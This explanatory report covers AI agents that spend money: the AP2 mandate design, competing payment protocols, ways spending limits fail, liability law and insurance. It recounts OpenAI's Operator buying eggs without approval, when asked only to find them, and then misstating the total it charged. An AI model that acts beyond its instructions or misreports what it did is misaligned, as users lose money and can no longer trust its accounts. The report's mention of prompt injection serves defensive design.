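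But the law places its duties on investment firms, and a private customer with an agent isn't one, so it is unclear whether the broker is trading algorithmically when it accepts the agent's orders. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks some cases could fall under the existing rules, particularly if the agent sets the price, quantity or timing. She also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading with AI as high-risk, a category with stricter requirements.

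In July 2026, the UK's FCA published the Mills Review on how AI could change financial services by 2030. The review discusses agents that influence consumers' financial choices, but Adoni found no direct reference in it to agents that trade.

Aristidou expects that the first question in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. To reconstruct the misread instruction, a court would need the customer's exact words, the prices the agent saw, the model version and any warnings the broker gave. With an outside agent, the AI company holds some of those records and the broker holds the rest.

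## Agent payment protocols and spending limits: Google's AP2 and the card networks

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make an agent's online purchases easier to check and to reconstruct after a dispute. The user signs a mandate, which is a record of what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the purchase check it before any money moves. These checks can stop an agent from going beyond its mandate. But the agent also drafts the mandate, so the user may sign one that contains a mistake.

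Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Lumar, a company that checks websites for technical problems, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026 and found no confirmed case of an outside company using it for live payments. Most shopping agents still fill in a shop's ordinary web forms, where AP2's checks don't apply.

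### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | Can a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and places the order | Yes, and one normally does |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandate and obtains consent | No |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods, as a digital wallet does | Yes, except for the checks |
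| Merchant | Sets the price and supplies the goods | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | Yes, except for the checks |

The checks always run in fixed code. AP2's designers assume that they can't prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The checks also help when an agent makes an unintentional mistake, because they don't depend on the agent's reasoning. One company may fill several of the five roles, or all of them, but it is then checking its own agent.

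The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network check the Payment Mandate, which covers the money. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed description of the basket, so nobody can use the payment for a different basket.

Each mandate can be open, setting conditions such as a maximum price, or closed, authorizing one exact purchase. If the user is present, they review the final basket and sign the closed mandates. If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own key. The open mandates specify that key, so a different agent can't use them.

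The user can sign with a digital credential, such as one in a wallet app. The company that provides the agent can instead sign after the user consents, but then everyone else has to trust that the company actually got the user's consent. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt that records whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

Articles about the 2025 version use other names for the mandates. In *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a user who was present for the purchase signed a Cart Mandate, and a user who would be absent signed an Intent Mandate. A separate Payment Mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. The Intent Mandate could include the request as restated by the agent in plain language. Version 0.2 relies on conditions that a program can check.

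### Buying two office chairs

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy two office chairs, at most $400 in total, by Friday," and then goes to work. The agent searches a furniture shop and drafts two open mandates. In simplified form, they might look like this:

```
CHECKOUT MANDATE (open)
  Quantity            2
  Acceptable items    CH-114  Compact Office Chair, Black
                      CH-115  Compact Office Chair, Grey
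  Allowed merchant    Northside Furniture

PAYMENT MANDATE (open)
  Maximum amount      40000 US cents
  Allowed payee       Northside Furniture
  Payment date        Friday or earlier
  Valid only with     the Checkout Mandate above
```

The trusted surface displays these conditions, and the user approves them with a fingerprint. The agent then fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. If the payment meets the conditions, the credential provider releases a payment token.

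The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks the goods, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this basket before taking the money.

Suppose the agent misreads the listing. The "Compact Office Chair" is a children's desk chair, though this isn't in the title. Two black ones cost $390. In one case delivery is free, and in the other the agent overlooks a $30 delivery charge.

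| Check | Who makes it | $390 with free delivery | $420 with delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatures are genuine | Everyone who receives a mandate | Pass | Pass |
| The payee is on the list | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| The total is at most $400 | Credential provider | Pass | Fail |
| The payment date is Friday or earlier | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| The shop is on the list | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |
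| The item codes and quantity match | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |
| The basket hasn't changed | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |

The $420 order fails because the credential provider refuses to release a token. It sends the agent a rejection, and the agent can try a cheaper basket. The shop would also have rejected an order for three chairs, or for any chair whose code wasn't on the list. But the $390 order passes every check, and the user receives two chairs that are too small.

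The user also wanted the chairs to arrive by Friday, but version 0.2 defines no condition for a delivery date. It can limit only the time of payment, so the shop could take the money on Thursday and deliver two weeks later without breaking the mandate.

Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the shop counts the acceptable items in the basket and compares the total with the quantity allowed. A basket with one black chair and one grey chair would therefore pass. Another part of the documentation seems to rule out such a mix, so two shops might treat the same basket differently.

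### When the user signs the agent's mistake

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* presents signed mandates as the safeguard against an agent that invents product details. This works well if the agent makes the error after the user signs, because the purchase will no longer match the mandate. If the error is already in the mandate the agent drafted, the only safeguard is for the user to notice it before signing, and even a professional trader at Citigroup has missed an error.

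A signature can also count against the user later. The 2025 documentation gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones. The mandate is evidence of the user's approval if they approved the basket with the blue shoes, and of the agent's error if it bought them against the user's instructions. The children's chairs are like the first case, because the user approved them without ever wanting them.

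An approval screen that showed the user's original sentence next to the shop's own photograph and size details could reduce such mistakes, because many people would notice that the seat was too low. Version 0.2 has no standard field for the user's original words, so they aren't automatically part of the evidence.

If the shop is unsure what the user wants, it can ask them to come back. In the 2025 documentation, a merchant with three kinds of concert seat lets the user choose among them, though it could also sell the cheapest tickets that meet the conditions. Each merchant has to weigh the sales lost by asking against the returns caused by guessing. The shop selling the chairs would have no reason to ask, since the mandate lists the exact product codes.

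### What fixed code can check

Fixed code can compare prices, dates, quantities and product codes, but it cannot judge whether a chair is comfortable or suits an adult, so some ordinary requests are hard to express. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000, bought as soon as they go on sale. AP2's standard conditions cover the number of tickets and the price. To cover the location, the agent would have to list the codes of every acceptable seat, and those codes may not exist when the user signs.

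Developers can add new conditions, such as a delivery date, if they define exactly how a program should check them. A company that receives a condition it doesn't recognize must treat it as failed, because ignoring it could mean approving a purchase the user had ruled out. As a result, a new condition will block purchases until shops and wallets support it, though they can ask the user in the meantime.

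Separating the goods from the money also helps keep the buyer's spending limit from the shop, which would have little reason to offer a lower price if it knew the buyer would pay up to $400. That maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which the shop doesn't need to see unless it also processes its own payments. In the 2025 version, the merchant received the Intent Mandate, which included the $1,000 budget in the concert example.

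### Using one mandate twice

AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Otherwise it could buy the same thing several times. Imagine that the mandate for the chairs allows two shops. The agent orders from one of them, and the confirmation gets lost. It assumes that the order failed and buys from the other:

$390 + $390 = $780

Each payment is under $400, and neither shop knows about the other's sale. An agent that followed the rule would wait, because a missing confirmation isn't a rejection.

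Nobody else has to enforce this rule. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, credential providers, card networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical standard means that doing so is optional. The same document says the conditions keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". That is true for a single payment, but for repeated payments it depends on the agent following the rule or one of these companies choosing to check for overlaps.

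The credential provider is in the best position to make this check, since it releases the payment tokens and can see when two requests come from the same mandate. Requiring credential providers to make it would close most of the gap, but not where a mandate lets the agent choose between wallets from different companies.

The agent's developer can also build the check into fixed code. The security document assigns the check to the agent's language model, the part most likely to forget. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a better arrangement, in which a separate program holds the agent's key and examines each closed mandate before signing it. If an agent lost its memory in a restart, as Lobstar Wilde did, that program would still have a record of the first order.

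A user who wants repeat purchases can add a recurrence condition, such as once a month for a year, and a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a running total but doesn't specify which company must keep it. If the user allows two cards from different wallets and each wallet counts only its own payments, the agent could spend up to $2,000 on a $1,000 budget. The limit on the number of payments is also worded loosely enough that a company could interpret a maximum of 12 as allowing a thirteenth.

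A limit on total spending is harder to implement than a limit on a single payment, because the checking program has to keep track of earlier purchases. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, documentation from a small company that sells a mandate checker, says the product records budget and recurrence conditions but doesn't yet enforce them, so a user could sign a $1,000 budget without knowing that the checker won't enforce it.

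### Limits in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a competing standard of the same name from OpenAI, Stripe and Meta. The standard puts the spending limit in the payment token. When a ChatGPT user chooses something to buy, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time to match the purchase and sends both to the shop's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop (OpenAI's *Key concepts*).

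The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* limits a token to one payment of up to $100, at one merchant and in one checkout session, and sets an expiry date. The *Delegated payment spec* from Adyen, another payment processor, lists the same fields. The processor enforces these limits, so an agent's attempt to use a token twice would fail whether or not the agent remembered the first payment. AP2 has no equally firm rule for open mandates.

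The token's limits don't restrict which goods the agent can buy, so the user has to notice that the chairs are for children before the purchase. A single-use token also doesn't stop an agent from starting a second checkout and getting another token, so the user needs an approval step or a limit on total spending.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its processor. A customer whose agent ordered the wrong chairs would return them as if they had placed the order themselves.

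### Card networks

The bank that issued a card already approves or declines every payment made with it. The bank normally sees the amount and the shop but not the individual goods. It could enforce a $400 limit on the chairs, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had bought two chairs or one expensive one.

Visa and Mastercard launched their programmes for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in 2025. Both use card tokens made for agents' purchases, and a bank can cancel these tokens without replacing the customer's card. In November 2026 Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

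These programmes have to add a record of what the customer authorized the agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for sharing it and asked for comments. With that record, a bank could decline an order for three chairs when the customer had authorized two. It still couldn't catch the children's chairs if the agent had mistakenly entered them in the record.

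Shops would rather not support a different system for each agent. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three payment companies are trying to make their systems work together. They will need to agree on what each limit means as well as how to send it. If one network counts delivery towards a $400 maximum and another doesn't, the second could approve an order that the first rejects.

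### Stablecoins and agent wallets

x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets programs pay each other for web services. It mostly uses stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's computer replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.

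In x402, the seller sets the price, so any spending limit has to be in the buyer's wallet. Like other push payments, x402 payments are usually final. Developers can combine x402 with AP2, and AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is absent. The AP2 mandate then limits the agent but doesn't make the payment reversible.

A wallet can also check the goods. *Agentic checkout*, the documentation of a small software project, describes a wallet that works with the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent gives the wallet a checkout session number and a maximum payment. The wallet fetches the basket directly from the shop instead of relying on the agent's description. It then checks the product categories, the price of each item, the shop's web address and the total. This wallet would have refused to pay for the small chairs if the owner had allowed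 only office furniture and the shop had listed them as children's furniture.

The table compares the four systems.

| System | Who enforces the limit | What the limit can express | Can anyone reverse the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant for goods; the credential provider, processor and sometimes the card network for money | Product codes, quantity, shops, payment methods, amount per payment, total budget, frequency, payment dates | Depends on the payment method |
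| Visa's and Mastercard's agent programmes | The card network and the bank that issued the card | Mainly amounts, shops and times; shared standards for what the customer authorized are still in draft | Yes, by refund and sometimes by chargeback |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment processor | One payment, with a maximum amount, currency, shop, checkout session and expiry time | Yes, by refund and sometimes by chargeback |
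| x402 and stablecoin wallets | The buyer's wallet | Whatever the wallet's developer has built | No, but the seller can choose to pay it back |

AP2 has the most detailed limits, but its strictest conditions depend on several companies doing their checks. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's limits are simpler and easier to enforce. For an owner who worries mainly about overspending, a single-use token from a processor is probably safer today than a detailed mandate that a wallet only partly enforces. For stablecoin payments, the wallet's limit matters most, because the money can't be recovered once it is sent.

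### How spending limits fail

A spending limit can work as designed and still let an agent spend far more than the owner expected, usually because it measures the wrong thing or measures it too late.

**Many small purchases.** A maximum per payment doesn't limit the number of payments, as with the café's $20 orders. A 30-day AP2 mandate for repeat purchases, with a maximum of $100 per payment and no total budget, would let an agent buy a $95 toner cartridge four times a day:

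$95 × 4 × 30 = $11,400

A total budget of $500 would stop the agent after five cartridges.

**Several agents sharing a budget.** Three agents share a monthly budget of $1,000, of which they have already spent $700. At the same moment each one checks the balance, sees $300 and places an order for $280:

$700 + 3 × $280 = $1,540

No agent has broken its instructions, but together they are 54% over budget. To prevent this, the payment system has to set the money aside before it approves an order. It would reserve $280 for the first agent, leaving $20 for the other two. The firm could instead give each agent a separate budget, but then one agent might run out while another had money to spare.

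**Pending charges.** A shop's charge may take a day or more to post to an account. Suppose that an agent has a limit of $500, but the program that enforces it counts only posted charges. If the agent spends $90 every ten minutes and each charge takes 24 hours to post, the program still sees a total of zero after:

$90 × 6 × 24 = $12,960

The program should count each payment against the limit as soon as it approves the payment, as US regulators require brokers to do with orders. This can make the limit too strict. A hotel that charges $200 for a room may first put a $300 hold on the card, which ties up an extra $100 of the budget until the hotel releases it.

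A cryptocurrency wallet may limit an agent's spending by number of tokens instead of dollar value. A 500-token limit is worth $500 in a dollar stablecoin. At the prices of the weekend when Lobstar Wilde gave away its holding, it would have been worth about $40,000 in SOL but only $4.20 in LOBSTAR. The limit's dollar value also changes with the market, so a sensible limit set in January may be worth much more by June.

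Similar confusion is possible with ordinary money. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. It also gives 1000.00 as an example of a total budget, without specifying whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If an agent wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and a wallet read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. The trusted surface might not reveal the error, because it could display the amount using the agent's interpretation. The wallet should therefore show the user how it has interpreted the limit.

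### The case for looser limits

A user could avoid most of these losses by keeping every limit very low, but then there would be little point in having an agent. If the user sets a firm maximum of $400 and the only suitable pair of chairs costs $404, the agent gives up, and the user has to approve the extra $4 or do the shopping again. Someone who says "at most $400" may mean exactly that or may have picked a round number.

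Expiry times involve the same compromise. AP2's documentation recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour, which is long enough to buy an item in stock. But the documentation also suggests asking an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months. A mandate that long gives the agent much more time to make a mistaken purchase, so the user should be notified when the agent buys something and have an easy way to cancel.

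It is possible to estimate when checking an order is worth the trouble. By Forter's figures, a firm that required approval above $200 would have to review 28 orders in every 100, and one that required it above $1,000 would review four. Suppose that each review takes five minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour. The stricter rule costs this much more per 100 orders:

24 × 5 ÷ 60 × $40 = $80

That is about $3.33 per review. If a typical mistake in this price range costs $120 after returns, the reviews pay for themselves only if they catch at least one mistake in every 36 orders. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than this may not need such close supervision, especially since reviewers miss some mistakes.

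The calculation uses averages, so it is a poor guide to rare, very expensive mistakes. The firm can deal with those separately by setting a hard cap on total spending. It can also allow larger purchases from shops that take returns than from sellers who want a bank transfer or stablecoins.

As at Citigroup, even a very loose limit can catch the largest errors. A $19,000 limit, ten times the most the office manager usually spent on paper, would have blocked the $64,000 order.

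## Who bears the loss: Quoine v B2C2 and a $31.43 grocery order

When software buys or sells by mistake, the deal usually stands, and whoever deployed the software tends to bear the loss. In 2017 a trading program in Singapore sold ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 250 times its market price, and a court later held that the exchange had no right to cancel the sales. In 2025 an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs after its user asked it only to find some. US payment law gave him few grounds to demand the money back.

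### A password change and a price of ten bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 but forgot to update this program, which lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders.

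On 19 April the exchange's software checked the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. It used the few remaining offers to calculate the cost of buying the ether back, determined that the customers could not repay, and bought ether for them at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the exchange's 20 best orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if it had too few orders to work from. (Citigroup's software filled a similar gap with a price of −1.) The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the difference was enormous:

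309.25 ether × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin

309.25 ether × 10 ≈ 3,092.5 bitcoin

The larger sum was worth roughly $3.7 million at the time. One customer, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange spent about 3,000 on its behalf because the software did not check whether the account held enough. That check would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

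### Whose knowledge counts

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A risk warning on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found the warning was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. In an earlier case, an online shop mistakenly listed a S$3,854 printer at S$66. Buyers ordered more than a thousand, and the court ruled that the shop did not have to fill the orders because the buyers had known the price was wrong.

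Nobody at B2C2 knew about the ether trades until they were over. Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. It argued that anyone offered ten bitcoin for one ether there would have realized that something had gone wrong. Four of the five judges called this artificial, because both sides had chosen to let programs trade for them without keeping a right to review the result.

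The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour followed from choices Boonen had already made. The judges asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. They considered his knowledge up to the moment of the trades, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves a program running to exploit it would get no protection.

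Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had twice lowered it, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had not thought in detail about why anyone might pay it. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract.

Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, though the court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the coins because their price had risen so much, and had left the amount of damages for later.

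Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented and would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. He thought any human would have seen that a serious breakdown had occurred, and that the law should not ignore this just because the trades took place around midnight with nobody watching.

The majority's rule puts the loss on the company that could have prevented it most cheaply, so exchanges have a strong reason to test their software. But it also gave B2C2 a claim to millions of dollars for about $15,000 of ether. Under Mance's approach, B2C2 would have lost only that windfall.

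### When one side uses a language model

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer chooses the price that a language model will accept. The developer knows that models make mistakes, but knows nothing about the particular deal. The owner may know only the instruction they typed. Mance's question, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the error, would be easier to answer.

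A language model may also produce written reasoning, which B2C2's program did not. Suppose an agent finds a $1,900 laptop listed at $19, writes "this is probably a pricing error" and orders ten. A court might treat the agent's owner as having known about the error, much as it can treat a company as knowing what its employee knew. The Singapore judges did not have to decide that question, and their ruling does not bind courts in other countries.

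### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). He logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, another delivery service. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase:

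```
One dozen large white eggs    $13.19
Delivery fee                    7.99
Service fees                    4.00
Priority fee                    3.00
Tip                             3.00
Bag fee                         0.25
                              ------
Total                         $31.43
```

Operator told him the total was $19.68. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* had stated that the agent "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

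### If Fowler had used a debit card

US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E covers debit card payments and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Under this regulation, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or code to, unless the customer has told the bank that the person is no longer allowed to use it.

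The egg order would have fitted this definition badly:

| Question | Answer for the egg order |
|---|---|
| Did another person start the transfer? | Unclear. A "person" under the regulation is a human or an organization, so the bank could argue that Fowler made the payment himself, using software |
| Did that person lack actual authority? | Probably, since Fowler asked Operator to find eggs and not to buy them |
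| Did the customer receive no benefit? | Doubtful, because the eggs arrived |
| Did the customer provide the means of access? | Probably, by logging in to an account with a saved card |

The last answer would probably have decided the case. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a customer who lets a relative or co-worker use a card. If that person spends more than the customer allowed, the customer is liable for the full amount. Fowler could have replied that he shared a grocery login and not a bank card, but the login let Operator spend from the card.

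This classification can change what a customer owes on a $5,000 purchase by $4,950. If the transfer is authorized, the customer owes the full amount. If it is unauthorized, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. Someone who waits longer may owe $500, or more if they also miss the deadline for checking their statement.

Regulation E gives fraud victims more protection, since it treats a payment by a thief who stole the customer's access code as unauthorized. A customer could therefore recover money that a criminal spent through a hijacked agent, but not money that an agent spent because it misunderstood instructions.

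### Credit cards and chargebacks

Fowler actually paid by credit card, so Regulation Z applied. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but its definition of authority is broader and includes apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's own conduct made it look as if the other person could use the card. An agent using its owner's account and saved card may well look authorized to the shop. Under one Citibank card agreement, cardholders must also pay for purchases by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible".

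Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, so someone who refused the eggs at the door would have a better case than someone who ate them. The cardholder must dispute the charge in writing within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it, and can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates.

Cardholders can also take some complaints about a shop to the bank that issued the card, but generally only for purchases above $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. The $31.43 egg order was too small, and Instacart had delivered what Operator ordered.

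A chargeback follows the card network's rules, which often give cardholders more protection than the law requires. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that don't match their description and a duplicate charge. An agent's misreading does not clearly fit any of them. The duplicate-charge ground may not help if the agent placed two separate orders, because the shop charged correctly for both.

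A successful chargeback normally moves the loss to the shop, which may have done nothing wrong. If Fowler had kept the eggs and won a chargeback, the seller would have lost the goods and the payment, and would probably have owed a fee. For most mistaken orders, the shop's returns policy is a fairer remedy, but few shops take back groceries.

### Is the order binding?

Besides disputing the payment, a buyer might argue that they never agreed to the purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, makes that argument difficult. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or saw the terms.

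In 1999, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They added that artificial intelligence might one day allow programs to act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

The act does let an individual cancel an order they made by mistake when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. This would probably not have helped Fowler, since his own agent made the mistake and online shops normally show the order for review before taking payment.

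### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. A bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. It can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right card or password. Unless customers acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, they usually bear no more than £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU.

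These rules may be more favourable to the owner of an agent that makes a mistake. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* that a bank may have to refund a customer who can plausibly say that the agent acted without being asked, even if the goods arrived. The firm expects some customers to abuse this and thinks the law may need to change. A bank could answer that the customer consented in advance by giving the agent permission to buy. Signed mandates like AP2's would help show what that permission covered.

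Shoppers in both places can also cancel most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason. A user whose agent bought two children's chairs by mistake could send them back, though perhaps at their own expense. The right does not cover food that spoils quickly, so it probably wouldn't help with eggs.

### Banks, shops and regulators in 2026

The largest US banks have mostly tried to keep outside agents from moving money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let agents log in to customers' accounts, although some services can still read account data. Bank of America plans to keep its restrictions until it is clear who is liable for a payment an AI authorizes, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents.

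Besides their concerns about security, the banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, Albu reports. That would be good for customers but expensive for banks.

In November Citi also changed its online terms. If customers give an outside agent access, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked it. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms and that Wells Fargo's new terms would take effect on 24 November.

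Citi's terms on hacking may not be enforceable in every case. US law does not let a bank take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E by contract. If a court decided that a payment by a hijacked agent was unauthorized, the bank would have to follow the regulation whatever its terms say. The terms are more likely to be enforceable for honest mistakes, because customers are already liable when people they authorize exceed their permission.

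In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting AI agents' losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Banks do have a problem with evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a discussion at the November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorized. In the egg order, the bank would have seen $31.43 paid to Instacart, while the request to "find" eggs was in OpenAI's records. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

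Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, distinguishes authority to spend from authority to judge in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). Fowler had not knowingly given Operator either. A user who tells an agent to buy "something nice" for a friend gives it both, and has a much weaker complaint than Fowler's if the agent chooses badly.

Merchants want to keep the payment when they have delivered what the agent ordered. Hogan Lovells advises them to keep better records of each order and to specify in their contracts who is liable. The card networks' planned records of what a customer authorized would help settle disputes but would not determine who should pay. US consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center, have long wanted Regulation E to cover payments that criminals trick people into making. Covering an agent's errors when no fraud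 is involved would expand the regulation further.

### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

In April 2026, a group that included researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University and Google DeepMind proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to compensate users without first settling these legal arguments. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on it for Fortune in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* "Probability is not a guarantee," one of the researchers, Wenyue Hua, told him. Making a model safer reduces how often it fails but does not repay users for the failures that still occur.

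*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the fee for an agent's work from the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, the user can also buy insurance. An underwriter sets the premium and may require the agent's provider to post collateral, which the provider can lose if the agent fails.

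In the researchers' example, a user called Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

| Item | Amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Money to exchange | $10.00 | Andy |
| Fee for the agent's work, held in escrow | $2.00 | Andy |
| Insurance premium | $0.20 | Andy |
| Collateral | $1.00 | The agent's provider |

If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy's loss up to an agreed limit. If Andy refuses to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

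These prices are illustrations, but they show what an insurer needs to know. If a failure loses all $10 and the underwriter keeps the $1 of collateral, each failure costs the underwriter $9. Ignoring its other expenses, it breaks even at a failure rate of:

$0.20 ÷ $9 ≈ 2.2%

That is about one job in 45. At the same 2% premium, insuring an average $218 shopping order would cost $4.36, which is probably more than most people would pay. But shops take many goods back. If one order in 200 goes wrong and the typical loss after returns is $60, the expected loss is 30 cents per order. An insurer that added 50% for expenses and profit would charge 45 cents, or $4.50 if one order in 20 went wrong.

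Nobody has good enough data yet to choose between those prices, and the researchers expect pricing the risk to be the main difficulty. Models also change every few months, so an insurer's past claims may be of little use in predicting losses from the next version.

The signed agreement has the same weakness as an AP2 mandate, because an agent can write its own misunderstanding into either one. To cover such a misunderstanding, an insurer would have to compare the purchase with the user's original request, and some users would claim to have meant something else.

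### Who would install the limits?

Small losses give individual users little reason to set up careful controls. Suppose that an AI company's agents place a million orders a day and that one in 1,000 is a mistake costing $31.43. If users bear the losses, someone who places 50 orders a year can expect to lose:

50 × 0.001 × $31.43 ≈ $1.57 a year

Few people would spend an hour adjusting spending limits to save that. If the company bears the losses, it pays:

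1,000,000 × 0.001 × $31.43 × 365 ≈ $11.5 million a year

Halving the error rate would then save the company almost $6 million a year, enough to pay for a team of engineers. The company can also add one approval check that protects every user, while users can only work around the agent's faults in their own accounts.

But an AI company that had to refund every unwanted purchase might ask for approval so often that users stopped reading the requests. Users would also have less reason to give clear instructions. Banks have already responded to uncertain liability by blocking agents, and shops that had to bear the loss might do the same or raise prices.

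A workable compromise would make the AI company pay when its agent breaks a stated limit or buys without a required approval. The user would pay for a purchase they knowingly approved from an accurate screen. Under this rule, OpenAI would have owed Fowler for the eggs. The children's chairs are a harder case because the user approved them from a description that left out the most important fact. Making the company pay for those too would encourage it to show better descriptions.

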